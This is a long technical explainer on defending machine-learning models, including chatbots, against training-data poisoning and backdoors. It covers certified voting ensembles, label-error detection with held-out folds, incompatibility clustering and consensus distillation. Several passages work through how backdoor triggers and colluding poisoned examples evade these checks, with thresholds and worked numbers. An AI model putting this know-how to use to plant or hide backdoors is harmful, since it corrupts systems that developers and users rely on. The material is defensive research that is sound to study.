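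A run-off needs no extra training, but it uses votes from models that initially voted for neither finalist, which can slightly lower accuracy. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, the run-off with 100 folds lowered certified accuracy from 46.16% to 46.09% against 5 changes but raised it from 22.8% to 26.9% against 20. The method helps most against large attacks, where a few extra votes for the winner matter more than an occasional wrong vote.

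### Separating the method from the extra models

Finite Aggregation trains d times as many models as disjoint training, so its results may be partly due to the extra computation. *Run-Off Election* tests a simple way to use the same computation, by training d models on each fold with different random seeds and averaging their scores. Each fold still has one vote, so a poisoned example can change only one vote. The paper then compares this ensemble with and without the run-off.

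The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. These are historical results from small networks, all published by 2023.

| Method | k | Models trained | Certified against 10 changes | Certified against 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint training | 50 | 50 | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| Disjoint training, run-off | 50 | 50 | 49.1% | 21.3% |
| 16 models averaged per fold | 50 | 800 | 50.9% | 26.0% |
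| 16 models averaged per fold, run-off | 50 | 800 | 52.7% | 27.5% |
| Finite Aggregation, d = 32 | 50 | 1,600 | 50.3% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation, d = 32, run-off | 50 | 1,600 | 52.6% | 22.0% |
| Disjoint training | 250 | 250 | 44.3% | 34.0% |
| Disjoint training, run-off | 250 | 250 | 46.1% | 37.9% |
| 16 models averaged per fold | 250 | 4,000 | 45.5% | 36.4% |
| 16 models averaged per fold, run-off | 250 | 4,000 | 46.9% | 39.5% |
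| Finite Aggregation, d = 16 | 250 | 4,000 | 46.5% | 37.6% |
| Finite Aggregation, d = 16, run-off | 250 | 4,000 | 48.3% | 40.7% |

With the number of models held fixed, the run-off improved every ensemble in the table by 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points. In 16 repetitions with 50 disjoint folds, results typically varied by about 0.2 points, so chance does not explain the gain. Averaging 16 models per fold raised certified accuracy against 10 changes by 4.5 points with 50 folds and by 1.1 points with 250.

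*Run-Off Election* reports its largest improvement, almost 28 points over Finite Aggregation, for 50 folds with 32 models each against 20 changes. Nearly all of it comes from the extra models, since averaging alone gave 46.95% and the run-off raised this to 47.61%. The averaging result is itself hard to explain, because 16 models per fold had given only 26%. On the traffic signs, going from 16 models per fold to 32 made almost no difference.

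For a developer with a limited budget, the number of folds matters most. Against 20 changes, 250 models trained on disjoint folds with a run-off did better than every 50-fold ensemble in the table, including those with 1,600 models. They also did slightly better than Finite Aggregation with 4,000 models and an ordinary vote.

### Certificates for linked data

All these methods assume that the developer knows how many folds one change can reach. That is less obvious when the examples are linked, as in a network of research papers that cite one another. Gosch and colleagues state the certificate in a general form for such data. They separate the part of the dataset that the attacker may poison from the part that the developer trusts, and divide only the first part into folds. If ρ(x) is the ordinary certificate from the vote count, the answer stays the same under any attack of size m with

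$$d_h\, m \le \rho(x).$$

The multiplier $d_h$ is the largest number of folds that one unit of change can affect. It depends on how the developer assigns the data to folds and on what counts as one unit. If the unit is one link and each link belongs to one fold, $d_h$ is 1, and a certificate of 12 covers 12 inserted or deleted links. If the developer copies each link into three folds, $d_h$ is 3, and the same vote count covers only four links. If the unit is the removal of all of one paper's links, and no paper has more than 12, $d_h$ can be as high as 12 even without copying, because each link may be in a different fold. The certificate then covers one such removal.

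Gosch and colleagues use the simplest case, in which each link and each label belongs to one fold and $d_h$ is 1. Replacing one link with another counts as two changes. For an attacker who can change both links and labels, they add the two counts.

The bigger difficulty is that linked datasets are often too sparse to divide. In experiments on Cora-ML, a standard citation network with seven classes, 40% of the papers were used for training. Dividing the labels into 281 folds left each model with about four labels, fewer than the number of classes. Even with 80 folds, accuracy was close to 40%, compared with about 79% for a single model. Dividing the links into more than 50 folds left the papers in each fold almost unconnected. The models then did no better than a model that ignores links and is therefore immune to poisoned ones anyway.

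Their remedy is to generate extra training data within each fold. When the labels are divided, a first step passes the labels in a fold along the links to neighbouring papers. A model then trains on the enlarged set, and its most confident predictions become further labels. When the links are divided, a similar step predicts missing links. A poisoned label may spread to many papers, but only within its own fold. The certificate is unaffected, because it already assumes that the attacker controls the vote of any fold with a poisoned example.

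## Using held-out folds to find poisoned examples

The ensembles described so far leave poisoned examples in the data and use voting to limit their effect. Folds can also help a developer find bad examples and delete them before training a single final model. Leave-one-fold-out training can't certify anything, but it is useful here because, for every training example, it produces one model that trained on most of the data but not on that example's fold. That model's output for the example is called an out-of-fold prediction.

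A model is a poor check on the labels it was trained on, because it learns to repeat them. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, fine-tuned an image classifier on photographs labelled by human annotators, with 39.4% of the labels wrong. After two passes over the data, the model's predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels, close to the true error rate. After 40 passes, they differed from only 0.6%, because the model had memorised the rest.

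Out-of-fold predictions avoid this problem. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the data into k folds and train k models, each on all the folds but one.
2. Run each model on the fold it did not train on, which gives every example one out-of-fold prediction.
3. Flag every example whose prediction differs from its label.
4. Remove the flagged examples, or have a person check them.
5. Train the final model on what remains.

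Suppose an attacker relabels ten unrelated spam messages as "legitimate" in a dataset of 1,000 messages. With five folds, each model trains on about eight of the ten. These eight have little in common with the two in the held-out fold, whereas hundreds of correctly labelled spam messages resemble those two. The model therefore classifies both as spam, and the procedure flags them. If the models also misclassify about 5% of the correctly labelled messages, the procedure flags about 50 of those as well.

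### Majority filters, consensus filters and micro-models

Carla Brodley and Mark Friedl studied this procedure in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999). They trained several kinds of classifier on the same folds, so that each example had several out-of-fold predictions. A majority filter removes an example if most of the classifiers disagree with its label, and a consensus filter removes it only if all of them do. On five datasets, filtering improved accuracy when up to 30% of the labels were wrong.

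Suppose three classifiers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. With two classes, the majority filter catches 97% of wrong labels and discards 2.8% of correctly labelled examples, while the consensus filter catches 73% and discards 0.1%. Real classifiers tend to make the same mistakes on odd examples, so both filters discard more good data than this calculation suggests. Brodley and Friedl recommended the consensus filter when data are scarce and the majority filter when they are plentiful.

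In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Gabriela Cretu and colleagues applied a similar idea to attacks rather than honest errors. They studied detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the detector learns to treat that attack as normal. Cretu and colleagues divided the traffic into short periods and trained a small detector, called a micro-model, on each. The micro-models then voted on which traffic was abnormal, and the final detector trained only on the traffic that passed.

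Micro-models are a form of disjoint training, since each learns from only one period. An attack that lasts an hour affects one or two of them, and the votes of the others remove it. The method assumes that most periods do not contain the attack, so an attacker who repeats it steadily for weeks can get it into most of the micro-models.

### Confident learning

Simple disagreement treats a prediction of 51% the same as one of 99%. It also works badly if a model is overconfident about one class, because the procedure then flags too many examples from the others. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, replaced it with a separate threshold for each class. The threshold for class j is the average out-of-fold probability of j among the examples with that label:

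$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p_j(x),$$

where $X_j$ is the set of examples labelled j and $\hat p_j(x)$ is the probability of j that the model gives for x. An example counts as probably belonging to class j if its probability of j reaches $t_j$. If it reaches the thresholds of several classes, the one with the highest probability wins.

Here is the calculation for eight messages.

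| Message | Given label | Probability of spam | Probability of legitimate | Probable class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | spam | 0.95 | 0.05 | spam |
| B | spam | 0.90 | 0.10 | spam |
| C | spam | 0.85 | 0.15 | spam |
| D | spam | 0.10 | 0.90 | legitimate |
| E | legitimate | 0.05 | 0.95 | legitimate |
| F | legitimate | 0.20 | 0.80 | legitimate |
| G | legitimate | 0.55 | 0.45 | not counted |
| H | legitimate | 0.80 | 0.20 | spam |

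The threshold for "spam" is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.10, which is 0.70. The threshold for "legitimate" is the average of 0.95, 0.80, 0.45 and 0.20, which is 0.60. Simple disagreement would flag D, G and H. Confident learning flags only D and H, because G reaches neither threshold. The results go into a count matrix:

| | Probably spam | Probably legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled spam | 3 | 1 |
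| Labelled legitimate | 1 | 2 |

The off-diagonal entries are the suspected errors. To estimate how many labels are wrong, the method scales each row to the full number of examples with that label. The second row includes only three of the four messages with its label, so its one suspected error becomes 1.33. The estimate is 2.33 wrong labels among eight, or 29%. A developer can remove the flagged examples, or use the estimate to decide how many of the most suspicious examples to remove.

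Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. One condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Another is that the model's probabilities, even if inaccurate, stay on the correct side of the thresholds. In their example, a dog is labelled "fox", and the thresholds are 0.6 for "fox" and 0.8 for "dog". If the ideal probabilities are 0.2 for "fox" and 0.9 for "dog", the model can overstate the "fox" probability by almost 0.4 and understate the "dog" probability by 0.1 without changing the result.

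### How well the flags match the wrong labels

Northcutt and colleagues tested the method with four folds on CIFAR-10, changing labels at random but making some pairs of classes more likely to be confused than others. With 20% of the labels wrong, the count matrix flagged 86% to 88% of the errors, and 67% to 70% of the flagged labels were wrong. Removing the flagged images and retraining raised accuracy from about 79% to 91%. With 40% wrong, accuracy rose from about 60% to 87%. With 70% wrong, it rose only from about 28% to between 32% and 42%, because the models making the predictions had learned mostly from wrong labels.

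Ordinary datasets have far fewer wrong labels, so a larger share of the flags can be false alarms. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used confident learning to search ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. Five people then checked each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the two largest datasets. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, ranging from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for a set of sound recordings. The false alarms included a photograph of part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside an aeroplane, labelled "airplane". These labels are right, but the pictures are unusual for their class.

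When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Confident learning flagged 275 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, and the checkers confirmed 54 as errors. The other 221 were only about 2% of the correctly labelled images, but they made up 80% of the flags. If an attacker has changed ten labels in a set of 50,000, the same 2% rate would flag about 1,000 unpoisoned examples. This may be acceptable if the developer has plenty of data and deletes everything flagged, although doing so removes rare but genuine cases first.

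The November 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues used a modern pretrained image model and four folds. Training a model for each fold on the other three took about 23 minutes in total. Across eleven datasets with wrong labels from human annotators, the web or random changes, 85% of the labels that confident learning flagged were wrong. Given a wrong label and a right one picked at random, the method ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 96.9% of the time. Its estimate of the number of wrong labels averaged 93% of the true number. It also flagged 4.6% of the images in a version of CIFAR-100, an image set with 100 classes, to which the team had added no wrong labels.

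The team's own method needs only the finished model. For each training example, it identifies which model parameters would change most if training continued on that example. A cat image with the wrong label produces an unusual pattern of changes, which becomes more typical of cats when the label is corrected. This pattern remains even after the model has memorised the wrong label. The method took 14 seconds for 5,000 images and separated right and wrong labels about as well as confident learning on the eleven datasets. It was correct about 94% of the examples it flagged, but its estimate of the number of wrong labels averaged only 74% of the true number.

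Wrong labels in real datasets can also be spread unevenly across categories. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 pages of a standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents into categories such as letters, invoices and CVs. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, but the share ranged from 1.5% for CVs to 31.3% for letters.

Held-out folds are unlikely to reveal an error that repeats. If the same kind of page has the same wrong label throughout a dataset, a model trained on some of the folds will tend to predict that wrong label in the others. Duplicates can have a similar effect, and Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test pages had a copy or near-copy in the training split.

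### Poisoned examples that support one another

An attacker can produce this kind of agreement on purpose. Suppose a training set of 50,000 messages includes 500 scam advertisements that contain the trigger "copper heron" and have the label "legitimate". Random assignment to five folds puts about 100 of them in each. The model that checks fold 1 has trained on the other four folds, which contain about 400 of the advertisements. If 400 examples are enough to teach it the backdoor, it classifies the advertisements in fold 1 as legitimate. Its predictions agree with the false labels, so the check flags none of them, and the same happens in every other fold.

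Confident learning doesn't solve this, because it uses the same predictions. The conditions of its proof also aren't met. Whether a scam is mislabelled now depends on whether it contains a certain phrase, not only on its true class. The model may also give a scam containing that phrase a 99% probability of being legitimate, which is far on the wrong side of both thresholds.

A calculation with the poison threshold T, the number of poisoned examples a model must train on before an attack works, shows how little room there is for detection. If an attacker inserts m examples at random, a model trained on all the data sees m of them and each checking model sees m(k − 1)/k. For the backdoor to work on the final model but not on the checking models, m must satisfy

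$$T \le m < \frac{k}{k-1}\,T .$$

With T = 250 and five folds, the check can catch attacks that use between 250 and 312 poisoned examples. With ten folds, the upper limit falls to 277. Any larger attack passes the check. Real thresholds are less sharp, but using more folds generally makes this problem worse because each checking model trains on a larger share of the poison.

The check can remove honest examples and keep poisoned ones. In the earlier attack on a spam filter, a word occurred in five legitimate messages and in ten of the attacker's messages, which were labelled "spam". With five folds, a checking model trains on about eight spam messages and four legitimate ones that contain the word. If that word decides the classification, the model classifies a held-out legitimate message containing the word as spam, and the check flags its correct label. The attacker's messages match their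 predictions and stay in the dataset. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* cites earlier work on the same weakness in methods that relabel suspicious examples, which can fail when the poisoned points "collude".

One experiment by Li and colleagues shows the effect of a shared pattern, although they did not test backdoors. They changed 40% of the labels in each affected class to one fixed, similar class, instead of spreading them over many classes. On CIFAR-100, confident learning ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a right one only 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Only 56% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Each checking model had been trained on folds containing the same change. Visual similarity between the classes must account for part of the difficulty, but the method that examines the finished model reached 93.5% on the same images.

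### Cross-validation scores and settings

For the same reason, a good cross-validation score is not evidence that the data are clean. Suppose the filter is wrong about 3% of honest messages and has learned the "copper heron" backdoor. Cross-validation counts 1,485 errors on the 49,500 honest messages and none on the 500 poisoned ones, because the filter's predictions match their false labels. The measured error rate is 2.97%, slightly lower than the 3% it would be without the attack.

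A falling score can still reveal a cruder attack. Yasarathna, Munasinghe and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-validation for detecting label poisoning attacks*, studied two kinds of poisoning against random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. For systems that retrain as new data arrive, they proposed checking for significant changes in performance at each retraining. Their experiments support using this method to detect label poisoning. It can only detect attacks that change the score, so it would miss the "copper heron" attack.

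Cross-validation can also favour a setting that allows the backdoor even when the safer one is better on honest mail. If the safer setting in the earlier comparison misclassified only 2.5% of honest messages, counting the 500 poisoned messages as errors would raise its measured error rate to about 3.5%, and the developer would pick the other setting. Poison that makes up 1% of the data can outweigh a real advantage of up to about one percentage point.

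*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* measures how much the strength of the regularisation penalty matters when training data is poisoned. The experiments used simple linear classifiers, trained to tell apart two kinds of image, such as handwritten 0s and 8s, with 5,000 training images for each task. The attacker knew everything about the system and could replace up to 1,750 of the images with ones designed to raise the error rate.

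When the penalty was chosen in advance by five-fold cross-validation on clean data, the attack raised the error rate sharply, much as it did with no penalty. A very strong fixed penalty limited the damage but lowered accuracy when there was no attack. Choosing the penalty on 500 to 1,000 trusted images gave the best compromise. As the attacker added poison, the chosen penalty grew and then levelled off, and the error rate rose only moderately. A larger trusted set did not always help, since the attacker could use it too.

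The penalty in this comparison was chosen by cross-validation on clean data, so the experiment shows the harm from a setting that does not adapt to the attack, not from one the attacker has influenced. The experiment also covers only attacks on general accuracy. A developer could not use a trusted set without the trigger to detect a backdoor, or to identify which of two equally accurate settings prevents it.

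### Checking with models trained on small subsets

The obvious fix is to train each of the five checking models on only one fold, so that each sees about 100 of the 500 advertisements. That is below the threshold of 250, so none of the models learns the backdoor. The four models that did not train on a given advertisement all classify it as spam, and the developer removes it. An attacker whose advertisements are assigned to folds at random would now need about 1,250 of them to get past the check, instead of about 313.

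This is the idea behind micro-models. Its drawback is that models trained on small folds are less accurate. Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 ensembles misclassified about 30% of new photographs with 50 folds and 44% with 250, so a majority filter made from similar models would discard roughly the same share of clean images.

Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, looked for a better way to form the subsets. They start from the observation that learning to recognise ordinary scams does not help a model predict the false labels on "copper heron" scams, and vice versa. To measure this for a set S, they train a model on a random part of S, often a quarter or a half, and calculate its average error on the whole of S. Call this error E(S). They then mix S with a second set T, train on a random part of the mixture and measure the error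 on S again, which gives E(S | T). The second set is incompatible with the first if it does not help:

$$E(S \mid T) \ge E(S).$$

Suppose a model's error on 900 honest messages is 4% when they are used alone and 6% when they are mixed with 100 poisoned ones. Its error on the poisoned messages is 2% alone and 5% in the mixture. The model then makes 54 errors on the honest messages and 5 on the poisoned ones, so its error on the mixture is 5.9%, which is higher than on either group alone. If no part of the honest data helps the model with any part of the poisoned data, and vice versa, the same argument applies to every mixed set. Jin and colleagues use it to prove that the smallest set with the lowest possible error is either entirely honest or entirely poisoned. A developer could find such a set, remove it and repeat until the whole dataset was divided into pure groups.

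There are far too many possible sets to search, so the practical method approximates this:

1. Train a model briefly on a random quarter of the data.
2. Measure its loss (how badly its predictions fit the labels) on all the examples, and keep those with the lowest loss.
3. Repeat with a random quarter of the examples just kept, keeping fewer each time, until about an eighth of the dataset remains.
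4. Set that subset aside and start again with the rest of the data.

For CIFAR-10, the team split the whole dataset into eight subsets over eight rounds. They did this three times and trained a new model on each of the 24 subsets. These models voted on the class of every image, much as in a majority filter. The team kept an image if the most common prediction matched its label, or if its loss was in the lower half for its class. A final round of training recovered some clean images that the vote had rejected.

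Ordinary folds split the data at random, which spreads the poisoned examples evenly, so each model trains on some of them. If this method works, most of them end up in a few subsets instead. The models trained on those subsets learn the backdoor, but the other models outvote them.

### Results and limits of incompatibility clustering

Jin and colleagues tested the method against 165 attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The attacks included small coloured patterns with false labels, larger pictures such as a peace sign as triggers, and altered images with correct labels. A defence counted as successful if the trigger then changed the model's correct answer to the attacker's choice less than 1% of the time. The method succeeded against 134 of the attacks. On a set of 24 standard attacks with small patterns, it succeeded against 22, while the best of three earlier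 defences succeeded against 5.

One of these attacks closely matches the example of 500 backdoored messages. The team put a small pattern on 500 pictures of horses and labelled them as deer. Without a defence, the trigger worked 87.8% of the time. The method removed all but three of the poisoned pictures, and the success rate fell to zero. It also removed 3,781 clean pictures, about 8% of the dataset. Across the CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy fell from around 93% to 91%. For comparison, the best certified defence that Jin and colleagues cite could guarantee only 16% of CIFAR-10 predictions against 50 poisoned images.

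The results were worse with more poison. The percentages below are the share of the affected class that the attacker poisoned. The poisoned share of the whole CIFAR-10 dataset is usually a tenth of that.

| Poisoned share of the class | Attacks stopped, all tests | Attacks stopped, larger pictures on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 of 55 | 6 of 8 |
| 10% | 48 of 55 | 5 of 8 |
| 20% | 36 of 55 | 1 of 8 |

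The method can miss almost all the poisoned examples. With 1,000 pictures of birds labelled as dogs, it left 981 in the dataset, and the trigger still worked 74.4% of the time. A subset can be easy to learn because it is poisoned, and if the poison spreads over enough subsets, the models that learned the backdoor can win the vote.

Jin and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method. This attacker first runs it on clean data, then poisons an equal share of each resulting subset, hoping the poison will again spread over all of them. The method still stopped 20 of the 24 attacks, compared with 22 before. However, the test covered only one strategy and used the same kind of poisoned images as before. An attacker could also try to design poison that helps a model learn the clean data, which would violate the assumption the proof depends on.

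The outcome also depends on how the developer trains the final model. The Sleeper Agent attack hides its poison in slight changes to correctly labelled images. Without a defence, it worked 49.1% of the time with the attacker's own training settings and 4.5% with those of Jin and colleagues. When they cleaned the data with their settings and then trained with the attacker's, the attack worked 14.1% of the time, compared with 2.4% for a model trained only on clean images.

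A developer cannot tell from a model's accuracy on clean images whether the cleaning failed. In two tests on CIFAR-10, the attacker poisoned images from every class and gave each one the label of another class. With 5% of the images poisoned, the method worked and the final model was 90.6% accurate on clean images. With 10% poisoned, the method missed 3,576 of the 5,000 poisoned images and the trigger worked 69.4% of the time, but accuracy on clean images was still 90.6%.

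## Choosing which examples share a fold

Incompatibility clustering is designed to gather the poisoned examples into a few subsets, whereas a hash scatters them over all the folds. Which is better for a vote depends on the number of poisoned examples. Suppose a developer buys 50,000 examples from ten vendors, 5,000 from each, and one vendor has poisoned all of its examples. A random split into ten folds puts about 500 of those in every fold. If 250 are enough to teach a model the backdoor, all ten models learn it. If each vendor's data form a separate fold, the poisoned examples reach only one model, and the other nine outvote it.

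A smaller attack reverses the comparison.

| Poisoned examples from one vendor | Random split | Split by vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 in each fold, no model compromised | 1,000 in one fold, one model compromised |
| 5,000 | 500 in each fold, all ten models compromised | 5,000 in one fold, one model compromised |

With k folds and a poison threshold of T examples per fold, spreading the poisoned examples across folds works better than keeping them together until their number approaches kT, here 2,500. Beyond that, the developer loses every vote at once. Developers rarely know T, which can be as low as a few examples for a conspicuous trigger. If one vendor might poison its whole delivery, keeping each vendor's data together is safer, because the developer then loses only one vote, whatever T is.

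### Certificates counted in sources

The proof for disjoint training still holds when each example's source determines its fold. A bad source can then affect only one model, so a certificate of 4 covers any changes to the data from up to four sources, however many examples each one poisons. With ten folds and a random split, even a unanimous vote certifies against at most five poisoned examples out of the 50,000.

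*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies this to federated learning, in which many phones or organisations, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. A server sends the current model to the clients, each client trains it on its own data and returns the changes, and the server averages them. A certificate that covers a fixed number of poisoned examples is of little use here, because a single malicious client can poison as many of its own examples as it likes.

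Cao and colleagues hash each client's user ID to assign the client to a group, train a separate model for each group and let the models vote. The certificate is again half the vote margin, now counted in clients. It also covers clients that tamper with the model updates they return rather than their data, because the proof assumes that a malicious client controls its group's vote. In one test, the team divided MNIST's handwritten digits evenly among 1,000 clients in 500 groups. With 100 malicious clients, certified accuracy was 81%.

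Such a certificate requires a reliable record of where each example came from. A developer who buys data under contract has one, but text copied from site to site on the web may have no clear origin. In federated learning, the user ID is the record. Clients cannot change it after registration, so a malicious client cannot move to another group, and the groups without malicious clients stay unchanged.

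Each source also has to cover the whole task. If only one vendor supplies photographs of horses, only one model can recognise a horse, and the other models outvote it. Small sources are a problem too, because a model trained on 100 examples gets the same vote as one trained on 10,000. The developer can combine small sources into one fold, but this leaves fewer votes and so smaller certificates.

The greatest danger is an attacker who poses as several sources. Someone who sets up six of the ten vendors wins the vote, and Cao and colleagues note that one powerful computer can simulate many fake smartphones. An outsider can have the same effect by poisoning a website that six vendors copy text from, because the poison then reaches six folds.

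Attackers find it harder to spread poisoned data over many dates than over many accounts. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, therefore divide the data by when they became available. Each month, the developer trains one new model on the data from the last n months, and the k most recent models vote. An attack that lasts τ months affects at most τ + n − 1 models, no matter how many examples or fake accounts the attacker uses. Two months of poisoning thus affect at most two models when n = 1 and four when n = 3.

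Splitting the data into folds by date requires that the attacker cannot backdate examples, although Wang and Feizi allow for one who blocks an honest upload and reposts it later. An attacker who adds a little poison every month still reaches every model. A fold by date may also lack examples of part of the task. Wang and Feizi built a test from 191,939 news headlines in 41 categories, published over 71 months, and most of the categories appeared in only some of the months.

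### Keeping what the sources agree on

A vote among source models works for choosing a label, but the developer of a chatbot usually wants a single model that writes text. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, propose a way to train one, called Multi-Source Consensus Distillation:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the starting model on each source's data.
2. Take every prompt in those data and generate a new answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a consensus rule combines the probabilities that the source models give to every possible next token.
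3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model on the prompts and the new answers.

The fresh model never trains on the sources' own answers. A prompt that contains a trigger stays in the data, but its new answer reflects only what the source models agree on.

The minimum rule takes the lowest probability that any source model gives each token, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose the starting model gives a token a probability of 10%, training on a bad source raises this to 50%, and training on an honest source leaves it at 10%. The minimum rule gives the token 10% before rescaling, while averaging would give it 30% and so keep half of the bad source's increase.

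The base-relative rule looks at how each source model differs from the starting model. Let $p_0(v)$ be the starting model's probability for token $v$, and $\Delta_i(v)$ the change that source $i$ made to it. The score before rescaling is

$$s(v) = \begin{cases} p_0(v) + \min_i \Delta_i(v) & \text{if every source raised } v,\\ p_0(v) + \max_i \Delta_i(v) & \text{if every source lowered } v,\\ p_0(v) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

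The rule therefore keeps the smallest change that all the sources support and returns to the starting model where they disagree. Narang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two sources and three tokens.

| Token | Starting model | Source 1 | Source 2 | Minimum rule | Base-relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 38% | 100% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| C | 60% | 0% | 62% | 0% | 47% |

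The lower of the two source probabilities is 38% for A and zero for B and C, so after rescaling the minimum rule always chooses A. Under the base-relative rule, A also gets 38%, because both sources raised it by at least 28 points. For B and C, one source raised the probability and the other lowered it, so those tokens return to their base probabilities of 30% and 60%. The three scores add to 128%, and rescaling lowers A to 30%. The minimum rule does better if A begins the behaviour the developer wants.

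In another example with the same starting model, source 1 gives the tokens 5%, 92% and 3%, and source 2 gives them 15%, 5% and 80%. The minimum rule takes the lowest value for each token, 5%, 5% and 3%, and rescales these to 38%, 38% and 23%. Token B, which only source 1 favours, is now more likely than in the starting model. The base-relative rule finds no change that both sources support, so it returns the starting model's exact probabilities. Rescaling can undo some of the protection that the minimum rule seems to give.

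The method assumes that more sources teach the wanted behaviour than teach any single unwanted one. The version described so far needs every source to teach the wanted behaviour. A looser version takes the q-th highest probability instead of the lowest, so only q sources need to teach it. The developer has to choose a q larger than the number of sources that teach any one unwanted behaviour, without knowing what those behaviours are.

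### Prefixes, hidden preferences and medical advice

Narang and colleagues compared their method with pooled training, which trains one model on all the sources' data, and with weight averaging, which averages the source models' parameter changes. Their first test used two sources of 1,000 examples each. Both taught the model to end every answer with a joke, but one also taught it to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". With the minimum rule, the fresh model ended 94.1% of 320 answers with a joke and used neither prefix.

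A second test replaced the prefixes with hidden preferences. Each source combined joke examples with lists of numbers written by a copy of the model told to prefer pandas or eagles. The lists mentioned neither animal, but training on such lists can pass on the preference. With the base-relative rule, the fresh model kept the joke in 86.2% of its answers. It named pandas 0.55 percentage points more often than the starting model did, and eagles no more often. In both tests, pooled training and weight averaging also preserved the jokes but kept more of the unwanted behaviour.

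The third test concerned harmful advice. Four source models learned to classify requests to a voice assistant and also trained on answers to medical questions, which were dangerous for one, two or three of the models. The table shows how many of 80 new medical answers an automated judge rated as bad.

| Method | One bad source of four | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 17 | 19 | 34 |
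| Weight averaging | 5 | 19 | 29 |
| Minimum rule | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| Three sources sufficient (q = 3) | 1 | 13 | 36 |
| Base-relative rule | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Fresh model trained with the base-relative rule | 4 | 3 | 2 |

With one bad source, weight averaging did about as well as the fresh model. The fresh model did better when half or more of the sources were bad, because a single clean source can prevent agreement on bad advice. When three sources were enough for agreement, the three bad ones could agree on their own. The fresh models still learned the shared task, classifying between 86% and 88% of the assistant requests correctly, compared with 66% for the starting model.

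These sources were less independent than separate vendors would be, because all the bad models trained on the same data with different random seeds, and so did all the harmless ones. Models from separate vendors might share less of the wanted behaviour. Differences in wording alone can reduce this overlap. When one source marked its jokes with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the minimum rule kept a marker in only 5 of 128 answers. Adding a step that compares the meaning of short continuations raised this to 111.

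The last step can also lose some of the benefit. In a separate test with six non-overlapping datasets, five of them containing bad medical advice, 5 of the 320 answers written directly with the base-relative rule were bad. The fresh model gave 12 bad answers, still fewer than pooled training (28) or weight averaging (43). The number of answers ending in a joke fell from 251 with the rule to 203 with the fresh model. Narang and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs may explain part of the decline.

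### The missing certificate

Consensus Distillation has no certificate, so the developer cannot tell how many poisoned examples it withstands. If every vendor has copied a few documents from the same poisoned website, all the source models may learn the same backdoor, and the consensus rule will treat it as a shared skill. The experiments do not show how many documents this would take or test sources that adapt their data to a known consensus rule.

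Narang and colleagues argue that a limit on the number of poisoned examples does not suit their problem, because a bad source can corrupt every example it supplies. A certificate that holds for up to a given number of bad sources would suit it better, but Cao and colleagues' proof relies on a vote among separate models. The fresh model is a single model whose training data depend on all the sources, so one bad source could in principle influence any of its answers.

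### Assigning examples by risk

When the developer does not know where the data came from, the examples themselves may offer clues. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, score each example for signs of a flipped label and use the score to choose its fold. They delete nothing, so a false alarm does not cost the developer an honest example. The score combines three indicators:

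- The boundary indicator measures how far the example lies from the line that a simple linear classifier draws between the two classes.
- The neighbourhood indicator finds the 50 most similar examples in the same cluster and compares the average distance to those with the same label and those with the other label.
- The position indicator compares the distance from the example to the centre of its own class and to the centre of the other class.

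Each indicator is 1 for a suspicious example and 0 for any other. The "Count" score adds up the three indicators, so it runs from 0 to 3. The "Max" score is 1 if any of them is 1.

One of two rules then assigns the examples to folds. "Round-robin" deals out the examples with each score evenly, so that every model gets the same share of suspicious examples. "Sink" sends all the examples with the highest score to one model and deals out the rest. If 40 of 1,000 messages have the highest score and there are five models, Round-robin gives each model eight of them, while Sink gives all 40 to the first model.

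Bena and colleagues tested this on Spambase, a set of 3,626 emails, and Musk2, a set of 2,034 descriptions of molecules. They simulated two attacks that poisoned between 2% and 11% of the data by flipping labels in one class, such as spam. One attack flipped the labels of the examples closest to the boundary between the classes, and the other flipped those closest to the centre of the opposite class. They measured recall, which for the emails is the share of spam that the filter catches.

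On the emails, a single model trained on the poisoned data had an average recall of 80.4%. The table shows how much ensembles of 3 to 33 models improved on this.

| Assignment to folds | Average change in recall (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Count score, Sink | +2.0 |
| Hash | +1.4 |
| Count score, Round-robin | +1.3 |
| Max score, Round-robin | +1.1 |
| Max score, Sink | −46.8 |

Spreading the suspicious examples evenly across folds worked no better than assigning examples by hash, which already spreads them fairly evenly. Putting them in one fold (Sink) helped a little, but only with the stricter score. The Max score probably marks so many clean examples as suspicious that Sink leaves the other models with too little data.

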